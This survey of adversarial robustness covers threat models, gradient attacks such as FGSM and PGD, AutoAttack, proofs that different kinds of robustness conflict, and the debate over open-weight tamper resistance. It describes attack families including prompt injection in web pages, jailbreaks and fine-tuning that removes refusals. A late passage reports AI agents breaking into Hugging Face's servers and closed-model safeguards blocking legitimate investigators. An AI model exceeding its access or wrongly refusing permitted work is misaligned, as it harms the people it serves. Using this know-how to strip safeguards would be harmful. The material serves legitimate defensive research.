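# Robustness of neural networks across adversarial attack families and limits under white-box access

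## Adversarial attacks, threat models and levels of access

An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make a trained neural network fail. The attacker may change the network's input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the wording of a request, or its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the network responds. The best-studied targets are image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong, usually while a person would still judge it correctly. Robustness is a model's ability to keep giving correct answers under attack. Researchers disagree about whether one model can be robust to all the main kinds of attack at once, and about how much protection remains once an attacker has the weights.

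Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled correctly, and used numerical optimisation to find a very small change that would produce a label of their choosing. AlexNet then labelled every picture in a random selection an ostrich, although the altered pictures looked the same as the originals. On MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (pixel values run from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to 0%, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but still left 51% of them correctly classified. A second, smaller network also misclassified 20.3% of the adversarial digits made for another network, but made no errors under larger random noise.

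### The parts of a threat model

A threat model specifies the attacker's goals, knowledge and resources, and what the attacker is allowed to change. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat the threat model as part of the defence, because without one nobody can say which experiment would refute the claim that a model is robust.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce the particular wrong answer the attacker wants. Sometimes only one kind of error helps the attacker. For example, a malware writer gains if a detector classifies the malware as harmless, but gains nothing if the detector flags an innocent file.

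The perturbation set contains every altered version of an input that the attacker may use. For images, it usually consists of every x′ for which D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where x is the original image, D measures the size of the change and ε is the budget. D is commonly an ℓp norm of the change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. An ℓ∞ limit therefore allows a small change to every pixel at once, while an ℓ1 limit allows a large change to a few pixels. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) gives the customary budgets for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, as 8/255 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. For ImageNet, which has larger photographs and many more classes, the corresponding budgets are 4/255, 3 and 40.

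These limits rest on the assumption that a small enough change cannot alter what a picture shows. Real attackers have no reason to stay within them, and Carlini and colleagues concede that ℓp threat models are highly limited. They defend using these models on the grounds that a model that fails against ℓp-bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones. It does not follow that a model that withstands ℓp-bounded changes will also withstand realistic ones.

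Attackers also have limited computation, which *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) counts as part of the threat model, alongside their knowledge and the constraints on how they can change the input. Slowing an attack down is a poor defence, though. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that if an attack succeeds equally often on two models but takes ten seconds on one and one second on the other, the slower model is no more robust.

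Once the threat model is fixed, the usual measure of robustness is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried. A better attack can only lower this figure, so any published robust accuracy is an upper estimate of the true one. Certified robustness avoids this problem by proving that no change within a stated set alters the model's output on a given input. Random testing cannot replace either measure. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion trials. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, whereas an attacker searches for it deliberately.

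They add that an attack breaks a defence only if the defence's designers claimed robustness to that kind of attack, which matters whenever a defence is tested against multiple attacks. If the designers claim robustness to ℓ2 changes of size 1.5, a successful ℓ∞ attack is useful research but not a break, because they claimed nothing about ℓ∞. A defence can therefore count as unbroken and still fail when someone rotates the image by a few degrees.

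### A map of attack families

An attack family is a group of attacks that change the same kind of thing. Poisoning happens before or during training, tampering requires access to the model itself, and the other families below attack when the trained model receives an input.

| Attack family | What the attacker changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ℓp-bounded changes | Pixel values, within a limit on the size of the change | Altering every pixel of a photograph by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels |
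| Spatial changes | The geometry of the picture | Shifting a handwritten digit by up to 3 pixels and turning it slightly |
| Perceptual changes and patches | Features that a person would overlook, or one small region without any limit on size | Spectacles that lead a face-recognition system to misidentify the wearer |
| Poisoned training data | The examples from which the model learns | Planted pictures that teach a classifier to give a wrong label whenever a certain mark appears |
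| Adversarial prompts | The text that a language model reads | Instructions hidden in a web page that an assistant reads for its user |
| Tampering | The weights or internal activations | Further training that removes a chat model's tendency to refuse harmful requests |

Some of these attacks have been carried out outside the laboratory. The US standards institute's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning (NIST, 2025) cites the spectacles, stop signs that a classifier mistook for speed-limit signs, and altered images that sent autonomous vehicles into the oncoming lane. The taxonomy covers more than changed inputs, including theft of training data, attacks that exhaust a system's computing resources, and malicious code in models from outside suppliers.

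In research on robustness, "all attacks" usually means all changes to the input. The phrase has the same meaning below, and changes to the weights are treated as a separate problem. Carlini and colleagues explicitly say that an attacker who flips bits in the weights or plants a backdoor during training is outside the scope of defences against adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) likewise use "multiple perturbations" to mean several ℓp norms together with rotations and translations.

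Tramèr and Boneh describe two ways to measure a model's error against several perturbation sets S₁, …, Sₙ. One averages the error over the sets, and the other lets the attacker choose the most damaging set for each input, which amounts to attacking with the union of the sets. Union accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every attack in a stated set. It can fall well below the accuracy under each attack alone. If a model classifies 60% of test images correctly under ℓ∞ changes and 60% under rotations, its union accuracy can range from 60%, if the same images fail under both, down to 20%, if the failures overlap as little as possible. Tramèr and Boneh also point out that an ensemble of two classifiers, each robust to one type of change, may be robust to neither.

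### A linear example

The choice of norm makes a large difference, and a linear classifier shows how large. Such a model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products to get a score, w·x, which decides the class. A change δ to the input shifts the score by w·δ. If the norm of δ may not exceed ε, the largest possible shift is

max w·δ = ε‖w‖\*

where ‖w‖\* is the dual norm of the weights: their ℓ1 norm when the limit on δ is ℓ∞, their ℓ2 norm when it is ℓ2, and their ℓ∞ norm when it is ℓ1.

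The same ε allows attacks of very different strength under different norms. Suppose a linear model computes a score from 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.01, and ε = 0.1. Under the ℓ∞ limit, the attacker can move every input by 0.1, so each contributes 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 and the score shifts by 1.0. The ℓ2 limit applies to all the changes combined. If the attacker moves every input equally, each can move by only 0.1/√1000, or about 0.003, and the score shifts by about 0.032. Under the ℓ1 limit, the sizes of the changes can add up to only 0.1, so the score shifts by at most 0.001, however the changes are distributed. To match the ℓ∞ attacker's shift of 1.0, the ℓ2 attacker would need an ε of about 3.2 and the ℓ1 attacker an ε of 100.

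The direction of each change matters as well as its size, so random noise has little effect. If someone moved each of the 1,000 inputs up or down by 0.1 at random, the effects would mostly cancel and the score would typically shift by about 0.032 instead of 1.0.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) analyzes the ℓ∞ case. In a linear model with n weights of average magnitude m, changing each input by at most ε can change the score by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs. On a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, this attack raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25.

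They then carried the idea over to deep networks. In place of the weights they used the gradient of the loss, the loss being a number that is large when the network is wrong and the gradient being the list of rates at which the loss rises as each pixel changes. Their fast gradient sign method takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

θ is the network's weights and y is the correct label. One such step, again at ε = 0.25, made a deep network misclassify 89.4% of the MNIST test digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

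*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) casts doubt on Goodfellow and colleagues' conclusion that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. It found that the original and altered inputs lay in different linear regions of the network, and that the network was markedly less linear along the attack direction than along a random one. The dual-norm formula is therefore exact for linear models but only a guide for deep ones. It still suggests that robustness to all attacks may be hard to achieve, since the effect of an ℓ∞ attack depends on the sum of the absolute weights and that of an ℓ1 attack on the largest absolute weight. Tramèr and Boneh prove that on one simple task the two kinds of robustness are mutually exclusive.

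### Adversarial training and projected gradient descent

Adversarial training means training a model on attacked inputs that the training procedure generates as it goes. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of 𝔼₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum represents an attacker who, given the current weights, looks for the change δ in the perturbation set S that makes the loss as large as possible. Training solves the outer minimum by choosing weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the data (𝔼 denotes the average). If the worst-case loss is small for an input, no permitted change to that input can do much harm. Training on this objective therefore aims for resistance to every change in S, not only to those made by a known attack.

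Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a sizeable deep network. Mądry and colleagues approximate the solution with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps. For an ℓ∞ limit, PGD runs as follows.

1. Start from the picture x plus a random change inside the perturbation set.
2. Run the network on the current picture and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel.
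3. Move each pixel by a small fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a pixel now differs from its original value by more than ε, set it back to the edge of the permitted interval. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times and keep the final picture.

In symbols, with Π for the projection and t for the number of the step:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

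On CIFAR-10 the researchers trained with a budget of 8 brightness levels and seven attack steps of 2 levels each. Seven steps can move a pixel 14 levels, nearly the full width of the permitted interval from 8 below its original value to 8 above. They then updated the weights on the attacked images as in ordinary training. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient at the worst-case input gives a valid direction for lowering the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold here, because the networks' functions have kinks and the attack finds only approximate worst cases, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

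The MNIST model's accuracy was 98.8% on unaltered digits and 89.3% under the hardest PGD attack, which used 100 steps and 20 random starts. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 87.3% without an attack and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. Training on the one-step method instead gave no protection against PGD at large budgets, because the network adapted to the narrow range of examples that a single step produces.

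The reliability of these figures depends on how close PGD comes to finding the worst case. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. The evidence supports this for their own models, but it does not rule out rare, much worse changes to an image that gradients do not lead to, and it does not cover defences of a different design.

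### AutoAttack and the fixed test suite

Later evaluations showed that the doubt was justified, though the problem was mostly how people used PGD. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced its failures to the fixed step size and the usual loss, cross-entropy. The user has to choose the step size, and keeping it fixed often leaves the search stuck. The gradient of cross-entropy shrinks to zero when a network is extremely confident, so multiplying all of a network's class scores by a large constant can make the attack fail without changing any of the network's decisions. On one CIFAR-10 defence, accuracy was 79.7% under a cross-entropy attack and 41.2% under the same search with a different loss.

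Their remedy, Auto-PGD, begins with a step of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. It halves the step if fewer than 75% of recent moves raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, and then resumes from the best picture so far. The replacement loss divides one difference between class scores by another:

DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. Rescaling all the scores leaves the ratio unchanged, so the trick with the large constant no longer works.

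AutoAttack combines four attacks and uses the same settings for every model: Auto-PGD with cross-entropy; Auto-PGD with a version of the new loss that targets nine wrong classes in turn; FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces an error; and Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients and sends the model up to 5,000 queries. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Using different attacks helps when a defence happens to foil one of them. Against one CIFAR-10 model, FAB left accuracy at its unattacked 79.3%, while Square Attack cut it to 20.4% and the four together cut it to 18.5%.

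Croce and Hein ran the suite on 49 published models without random components. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The gap exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. The remaining model differed by 0.03 points. On CIFAR-10, the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' method fell only from 47.0% to 44.0%, whereas that of one later defence fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.9%, well below the older method it was reported to surpass.

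A fixed suite of attacks became standard because it made results comparable and stopped developers of a defence, who gain most from a weak attack, from choosing the attack themselves. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, adopted AutoAttack. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports more than 120 defences on the leaderboard, and in 2026 Scionis and colleagues describe its ranking as still based on AutoAttack. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack only as a minimum test. It cannot replace an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets, and Carlini and colleagues consider evaluation without adaptive attacks to be of very limited use.

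When Scionis and colleagues ranked robust models over a range of budgets instead of one, 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places under ℓ2 changes. AutoAttack itself is still a rather strong attack. On a score where 100% means as strong as a large pool of attacks combined, it reached at least 98.3% for ℓ∞ changes on each of 13 models set aside for testing, though it dropped as low as 93.7% on one model for ℓ2 changes. A high place on the leaderboard is therefore decent evidence of robustness under one norm at one budget, but hardly any evidence of robustness to rotations, patches or prompts.

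### Three levels of access

The last part of a threat model is what the attacker knows. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs, while one with white-box access has the weights. There are also intermediate cases, since a defender may reveal or withhold the network's architecture, its training data or the random choices it makes at run time. A more important distinction, which the term "white-box" doesn't specify, is whether the attacker can only read the weights or can also change them. The three levels of access are therefore black-box access, white-box access that is read-only, and white-box access that lets the attacker change the weights.

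An attacker who can only query a model has to work from its outputs, which may be detailed scores or only labels. Square Attack uses scores to test random changes to the input and keeps those that move the model closer to an error. The attacker can also train a substitute network, create adversarial examples against it, and rely on the transfer between networks that Szegedy and colleagues observed.

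At the next level, the attacker can read the weights but cannot change the deployed model. This happens when a company builds a service on an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, run and alter, and hosts it on its own machines. The attacker can compute exact gradients on a private copy, run PGD for as many steps as they like, and submit only the finished input. Most of the tests described above assume this situation. Carlini and colleagues justify the assumption by Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that security must not depend on keeping the workings of a system secret. They allow small secrets that the defender can easily replace and the attacker cannot extract, such as fresh random numbers. Robustness at this level implies robustness to attackers who can only query the model, but the reverse does not hold, partly because some defences hide useful gradients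 without removing the adversarial examples, a fault known as gradient masking.

An attacker who can alter a copy of the model does not need to stay within any perturbation set. Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal activations, for example by further training. Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safeguard survives tampering that leaves the model useful. A robustness certificate does not protect against tampering, because it covers only one fixed set of weights. How much the attacker gains depends on what the model is for. Altering a private copy of a malware detector does not affect the detector on someone else's server. With a language model or an image generator, however, the attacker usually wants the output itself, which a private copy can supply.

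## The main views and the questions that divide them

Researchers who study image classifiers disagree about whether one trained model can withstand many kinds of attack. For language models and image generators, the main dispute is whether developers can still prevent misuse after releasing the weights. Few people hold any of these views without qualification, and several have argued for more than one.

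### Training for broad robustness

On the optimistic view, models fail against several attacks at once because training methods are still poor. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020) argue this in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*. Earlier methods ran a separate attack for each norm, searching only that norm's perturbation set, and trained on the results. Maini and colleagues argue that such training tends to produce a model that resists some attacks very well and others hardly at all. In their view, it never properly solved the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues for the union of the perturbation sets. If existing methods solve that problem badly, low union accuracy is only weak evidence that no broadly robust model exists. Maini and colleagues regard robustness to several attacks as a step towards their eventual goal of "universal robustness".

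In *RAMP*, Jiang and Singh (2024) explain the trade-offs as shifts between distributions. Attacking a collection of photographs changes its statistics, and ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks change them in different ways. A model that adapts to one attacked collection does worse on the others and on unaltered photographs. Jiang and Singh think a better training objective can reduce this trade-off, for example by rewarding the model for giving similar answers to different attacked versions of the same picture. They also think the problem is smaller than it looks, because at the usual CIFAR-10 budgets the ℓ2 set lies mostly inside the convex hull of the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ sets (the smallest convex region that contains both), so training mainly has to reconcile those two. They expect the benefits to extend to attacks not used in training, and they use "universal robustness" to mean resistance to a range of unseen attacks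 and ordinary image corruptions.

Larger models and more data are another reason for optimism. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) asked whether a lack of scale explains why nobody has solved adversarial robustness even on CIFAR-10. They fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict robustness from the size of the model, the amount of training data and the quality of synthetic images. A developer can use these formulas to forecast how much extra computation will improve robustness, and to avoid training a model that is too large or too small for its data.

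Bartoldson and colleagues only partly support the optimistic view. They conclude that scale alone is not enough, and they studied only ℓ∞ attacks on one dataset. They call for more efficient training algorithms and better architectures. They also call for a new definition of the attack, because some permitted changes produce pictures that no longer match their original labels. If so, a perfect score is not a sensible target, and today's models are somewhat closer to human performance than they appear from their scores.

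### Conflicts between kinds of robustness

Better training may not be enough because, as Tramèr and Boneh point out, whether a feature of the input is robust depends on the attack. Suppose a classifier can rely either on one strong signal, held in a single input value, or on many faint signals spread across the picture. Small changes to every value can cancel the faint signals but leave the strong one intact, while a large change to one value can reverse the strong signal but hardly affects the sum of the faint ones. A slight shift or rotation can also move the strong signal away from the position the classifier relies on. If the data contain no better evidence, no training method can produce a classifier that resists all of these attacks.

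A defender who accepts this argument has to decide which attacks matter and make the model robust to those. Even defending against every individual attack may not be enough, because an attacker can combine them. Tramèr and Boneh show that a little pixel noise together with a small rotation can do more damage than either alone.

Tramèr and Boneh stop short of concluding that a model can only ever be fitted to a stated threat. They concede that their mathematical example is much simpler than real data and does not necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. They hypothesize that current models learn superficial statistics that share some properties with the example. A model that learned better features might therefore avoid the conflict between robustness to different attacks. Tramèr and Boneh also proposed ways to train against several attacks at once.

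### Planning for updates

Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, think it unlikely that any single model will resist all current and future attacks. Nobody can list every change that leaves a picture looking the same to a person, and researchers keep inventing new ones, from colour shifts to simulated weather. Dai and colleagues think the main problem is that robustness is defined as a game with one round. The defender trains and deploys a model, the attacker attacks it, and the defender loses if the error rate exceeds a threshold. The definition doesn't cover what the defender should do next.

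They propose a further goal, adversarial resilience. Suppose attackers discover a new type of attack at time t′. A resilient defence must then meet four conditions:

- On the attacks that were already known, the model's error is at most δ_k.
- Once the new attack is included, its error is at most δ_u, a limit that may be looser than δ_k.
- Within a short time Δt, the defender produces an updated model whose error is at most δ_k on all the attacks, including the new one.
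- The error on unaltered inputs stays at or below δ_c throughout.

Robustness in the usual sense is resilience at a single moment, but a company might accept 30% error on known attacks and 60% on a new one if it can bring the error back down to 30% within a week. Dai and colleagues have in mind systems such as filters for harmful posts, face authentication, watermark detection, and language models that face jailbreaks. Jailbreaks are inputs that lead a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse.

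Advocates of resilience acknowledge that it is difficult to achieve. When an attacked input arrives, the defender has neither its correct label nor the original, unaltered input, and many training methods need one or both. An attacker who knows that the defender learns from incoming inputs can send ones designed to spoil the next update. The updated model may also lose its resistance to older attacks. Quick recovery requires learning from a few examples, whereas adversarial training usually needs many.

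Dai and colleagues therefore define an easier problem, continual adaptive robustness, in which the defender finds out how the new attack works, perhaps from a published paper or the company's security team. The defender can then run the attack on labelled training data, which avoids the problem of missing labels and the risk of learning from malicious inputs.

This approach is compatible with training for broad robustness. Dai and colleagues want more research on defences against several known attacks and against unseen ones, since progress on either would also make a model easier to keep robust over time. The drawback of relying on updates is that the first attacks may succeed. This matters less for a content filter that misses some posts for a day than for a face-recognition lock that lets in the wrong person. Updates also require control of the deployed model, so a company cannot patch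 copies that other people have downloaded.

### Three ways to protect generative models

Developers usually train language models and image generators to refuse some requests. If they host the model, they can also filter its outputs, monitor its use and close accounts. Releasing the weights removes most of these options. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel explain in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that open-weight models have "no undo button" because people can copy, redistribute and retrain them indefinitely, and that developers have limited means of enforcing licences that forbid misuse. Users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they adapt it to their own purposes.

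Some researchers hope to build safeguards into a model's weights that survive even when an attacker can change those weights. A safeguard does all it can if removing it takes about as much data and computing power as training a dangerous model from scratch, since anyone with those resources could do that instead. It also succeeds if removing it ruins the abilities that made the model useful. The idea resembles adversarial training, except that the developer simulates an attacker who retrains the model instead of one who alters its inputs. On this view, the weakness of ordinary refusal training is little evidence against durable safeguards, because nobody designed it to withstand retraining.

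Others argue that a released model is safe only if it lacks the dangerous knowledge. A model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may still contain the explanation, and an attacker then only has to remove the refusal. If the developer keeps the relevant material out of the training data, the attacker has to find the knowledge elsewhere and teach it to the model. This argument works best for narrow, specialised knowledge, such as how to make a particular pathogen more dangerous. It is harder to apply to cyberattacks, which draw on the same programming skills that make a model useful. A model can also get missing facts from documents its user supplies.

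People who trust access controls doubt that safeguards built into a model's weights will hold. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, makes this argument in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. He argues that companies can put safeguards around a model they run on their own computers, but that the safeguards of an open-weight model are "effectively meaningless" because users can bypass them. A company that hosts its model can also detect misuse, ban the accounts responsible and use what it learns to improve its safeguards.

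Access can be controlled without keeping every model closed. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of openness, with full release only where there is credible evidence that developers and governments can manage the risks. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rejected a ban on open weights in a July 2026 post. He argues that barring US businesses from using such models would do little about cyberattacks or biological attacks, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. But he thinks open-weight models may be riskier than closed ones, and he wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also mentions recent research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on "modular training strategies" that might make open-weight models safer.

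### The case for open weights

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, replies that restricting releases does not address the real weakness. Many companies that keep their weights secret still let customers fine-tune the models (train them further on the customers' own data), and researchers have removed safeguards this way too. Gomes also expects restrictions to push users towards informal channels and foreign providers with less oversight, and to make countries that cannot afford to train large models more dependent on those that can. He would build controls into the hardware, for example by having chips keep a signed record of large training runs.

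His reply shows that closed models can be tampered with, but releasing the weights could still make a difference, because a company that offers fine-tuning can inspect the customer's data, test the altered model and withdraw it. Hardware controls are also a form of access control, and Gomes accepts that existing chips would keep running for years without them.

The best-known public defence of open weights is Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter signed by 25 companies and other organisations at its launch on 24 July. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the campaign to the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that performed nearly as well as leading US models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration had also been considering action against open models. By 2 August the letter had 235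 signatories, including Amazon and OpenAI, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Axios called Anthropic the most prominent holdout.

Much of the letter is about economics. The signatories argue that open weights let organisations use advanced models without training their own, strengthen competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. On security, they argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that outside researchers can find and fix flaws in a model they can examine. Closed models, they say, can suffer breaches or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and relying on only a few creates single points of failure.

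One incident supports the point about defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face used open-weight models to help investigate. According to CBS News, the safeguards of leading closed models had misclassified the investigators' work as an attack and blocked it.

The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. They therefore agree with their critics about the technical problem and largely disagree about whether the benefits outweigh it. Amodei accepts many of the economic arguments but doubts that open weights make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. His main example is biology, where he fears that a capable model could help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while a defence against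 it would take years. The Hugging Face case does little to reduce this worry, since defenders can repair software far faster than they can vaccinate a population.

The developer who blogs as antirez believes that AI may soon be very dangerous but considers open weights the least serious of the risks. He expects the first serious accident to occur inside a leading laboratory during testing of a new model. His argument concerns which risks to prioritize, not whether a safeguard can survive in released weights.

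### The questions on which the views part

Five questions separate these positions.

1. Is the conflict between kinds of robustness inherent? If a new training method raises union accuracy, some of the earlier trade-off was avoidable, but the gap that remains could still come from either the data or the method. A proof of conflict in an artificial task applies to photographs only if they share the property on which the proof depends.

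2. Does robustness extend to unseen attacks? If training on a few attacks also protects against very different ones, a defender will seldom need to update the model. Otherwise, safety depends on how quickly the defender notices a new attack and recovers from it.

3. Does scale suffice? The answer depends on whether errors keep falling as models and datasets grow or level off first, and on how much the improvement costs. It also depends on how many of the remaining errors are on pictures that people would misclassify too.

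4. Does access to the weights change the outcome, or only the cost? An attacker who can read a classifier's weights may simply find the same adversarial examples sooner than one who has to send queries. An attacker who can change a language model's weights may obtain answers that no prompt would have produced. Cost matters in either case, because a safeguard that only a wealthy attacker can remove still stops most people.

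5. Can a safeguard last while the knowledge remains in the model? If a modest amount of further training can always bring the knowledge back into use, developers who want to release weights safely will have to leave it out, and those who cannot do so will have to restrict access. If a safeguard can make that training nearly as expensive as building a new model, they could release the weights with the knowledge still inside.

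## Whether resistance to one attack must weaken resistance to another

Tramèr and Boneh provide the strongest evidence for an inherent conflict between kinds of robustness. They prove that, on a simple classification task, no classifier can do better on average against two small attacks than a classifier that ignores its input.

### One strong signal and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues devised the task to show that robustness to ℓ∞ attacks can reduce ordinary accuracy. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 input values:

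x₀ = y with probability p₀, and −y otherwise

x₁, …, x_d ~ N(yη, 1), independently, with η = α/√d

Here p₀ is at least 0.5, α is a positive constant, and N(yη, 1) is a normal distribution with mean yη and variance 1. x₀ is the strong signal, and the other values are the weak signals, each almost pure noise.

Suppose d = 10,000 and η = 0.02. A single weak value has the same sign as the label only 50.8% of the time. But when the label is +1, the sum of all the weak values has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 100, so a classifier that uses the sign of the sum is right 97.7% of the time. An ℓ∞ attacker who can change each value by up to 0.04 can lower the sum by 400, which shifts its mean to −200 and reduces accuracy to 2.3%. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can lower the sum by only 2, which barely changes the accuracy.

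A classifier that uses only x₀ has the opposite weakness. A change of 0.04 cannot reverse a value of +1 or −1, but an ℓ1 attacker can use the whole budget of 2 on x₀ to turn +1 into −1. The table compares the two classifiers, with p₀ set to 0.977 so that they are equally accurate without an attack.

| Classifier | No attack | ℓ∞ change of 0.04 | ℓ1 change of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the weak values | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |
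| Strong value alone | 97.7% | 97.7% | 0% |

### Why no classifier avoids the conflict

Tramèr and Boneh call two perturbation sets mutually exclusive if every classifier's average error over them is at least 1/|C|, where |C| is the number of classes. With two classes this is 1/2, the error of a classifier that always gives the same answer. Their first theorem states that ℓ∞ changes of size 2η and ℓ1 changes of size 2 are mutually exclusive on this task:

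½ [ R(f; S∞) + R(f; S₁) ] ≥ ½ for every classifier f

R is the error rate under the worst change in the set. The proof constructs one attack of each kind and shows that these attacks make examples with opposite labels look alike.

1. Take an example with the label +1 and lower every weak value by 2η. The weak values now have the distribution they would have under the label −1, while x₀ still indicates +1.
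2. Take an example with the label −1 and reverse the sign of x₀, which costs 2 in the ℓ1 norm. Now x₀ indicates +1, while the weak values still indicate −1.
3. The two altered examples have exactly the same distribution, so a classifier must answer +1 equally often on both. If it does so with probability p, its accuracy is p on the example whose label is +1 and 1 − p on the other.

The same argument works with the labels exchanged. A classifier's accuracies under the two attacks therefore add up to 1, and its average error is 1/2. A cleverer attacker could only increase the error. More data or a larger network would not reduce it, because the attacks remove the information that any classifier would need.

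The result depends on the attackers' budgets. If the ℓ∞ attacker in the example could change each value by only 0.01, the mean of the sum would fall from 200 to 100, and the classifier that adds up the weak values would still be right 84% of the time. It would also keep nearly all its accuracy under the ℓ1 attack. The two kinds of robustness are mutually exclusive only when each attacker can cancel or reverse the signal that the other cannot.

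Rotations and translations conflict with ℓ∞ changes in a similar way. Tramèr and Boneh arrange the input values in a grid and let x₀ vary around the label instead of always being +1 or −1. Since the weak values all have the same distribution, exchanging them has no effect, and the attacker gains only by moving x₀ to one of N positions. A classifier that ignores all N positions and relies on the remaining weak values is vulnerable to ℓ∞ changes. If it relies on x₀, the attacker can hide x₀ among the weak values. The average error of any classifier is at least 1/2 − O(1/√N), a bound that approaches 1/2 as N grows.

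Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give N = 7 × 7 = 49. With α = 2 and at least 200 weak values, one classifier has an error below 10% under the ℓ∞ attack, and another does under the spatial attack. But Tramèr and Boneh estimate numerically that any single classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5%.

### Mixed attacks

Union accuracy measures robustness to an attacker who chooses one kind of change for each input. Tramèr and Boneh also consider affine attacks, in which the attacker uses a fraction β of one budget and 1 − β of the other on the same input.

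Against a linear classifier, mixing two ℓp attacks gains nothing. The resulting shift in the score is a weighted average of the shifts that the two attacks would cause separately, so it cannot exceed the larger one. Against a non-linear classifier, mixing can make all the difference. Take the example above again, but with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 and an ℓ1 budget of 3. Tramèr and Boneh give a classifier that is right at least 65% of the time when the attacker must choose one kind of change:

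f(x) = sign( 3 · sign(x₀) + 0.02 · (x₁ + … + x_d) )

The formula uses only the sign of x₀, which limits how much an ℓ1 attacker can gain by changing x₀. But an attacker who combines both kinds of change can use a third of the ℓ1 budget to set x₀ to zero and two thirds of the ℓ∞ budget to shift every weak value by 0.02, which brings their means to zero. This leaves only noise, so no classifier can be right more than half the time. A model can therefore have decent union accuracy on a task where no model could resist the mixed attack.

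Mixing pixel noise with a rotation or shift can help the attacker even against a linear classifier. In experiments on CIFAR-10, a network trained on both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks classified 61.1% of images correctly under the union and 58.0% under mixtures. For a network trained on ℓ∞ attacks and spatial changes, accuracy dropped more, from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Union accuracy can thus considerably overstate robustness when the attacks change different properties of a picture.

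### How far the proof applies to photographs

The proof requires the attacks to make examples from different classes indistinguishable, as they do in its artificial task. A person can usually tell a cat under faint noise from a dog with a few altered pixels, so ordinary pictures must contain evidence that survives both changes.

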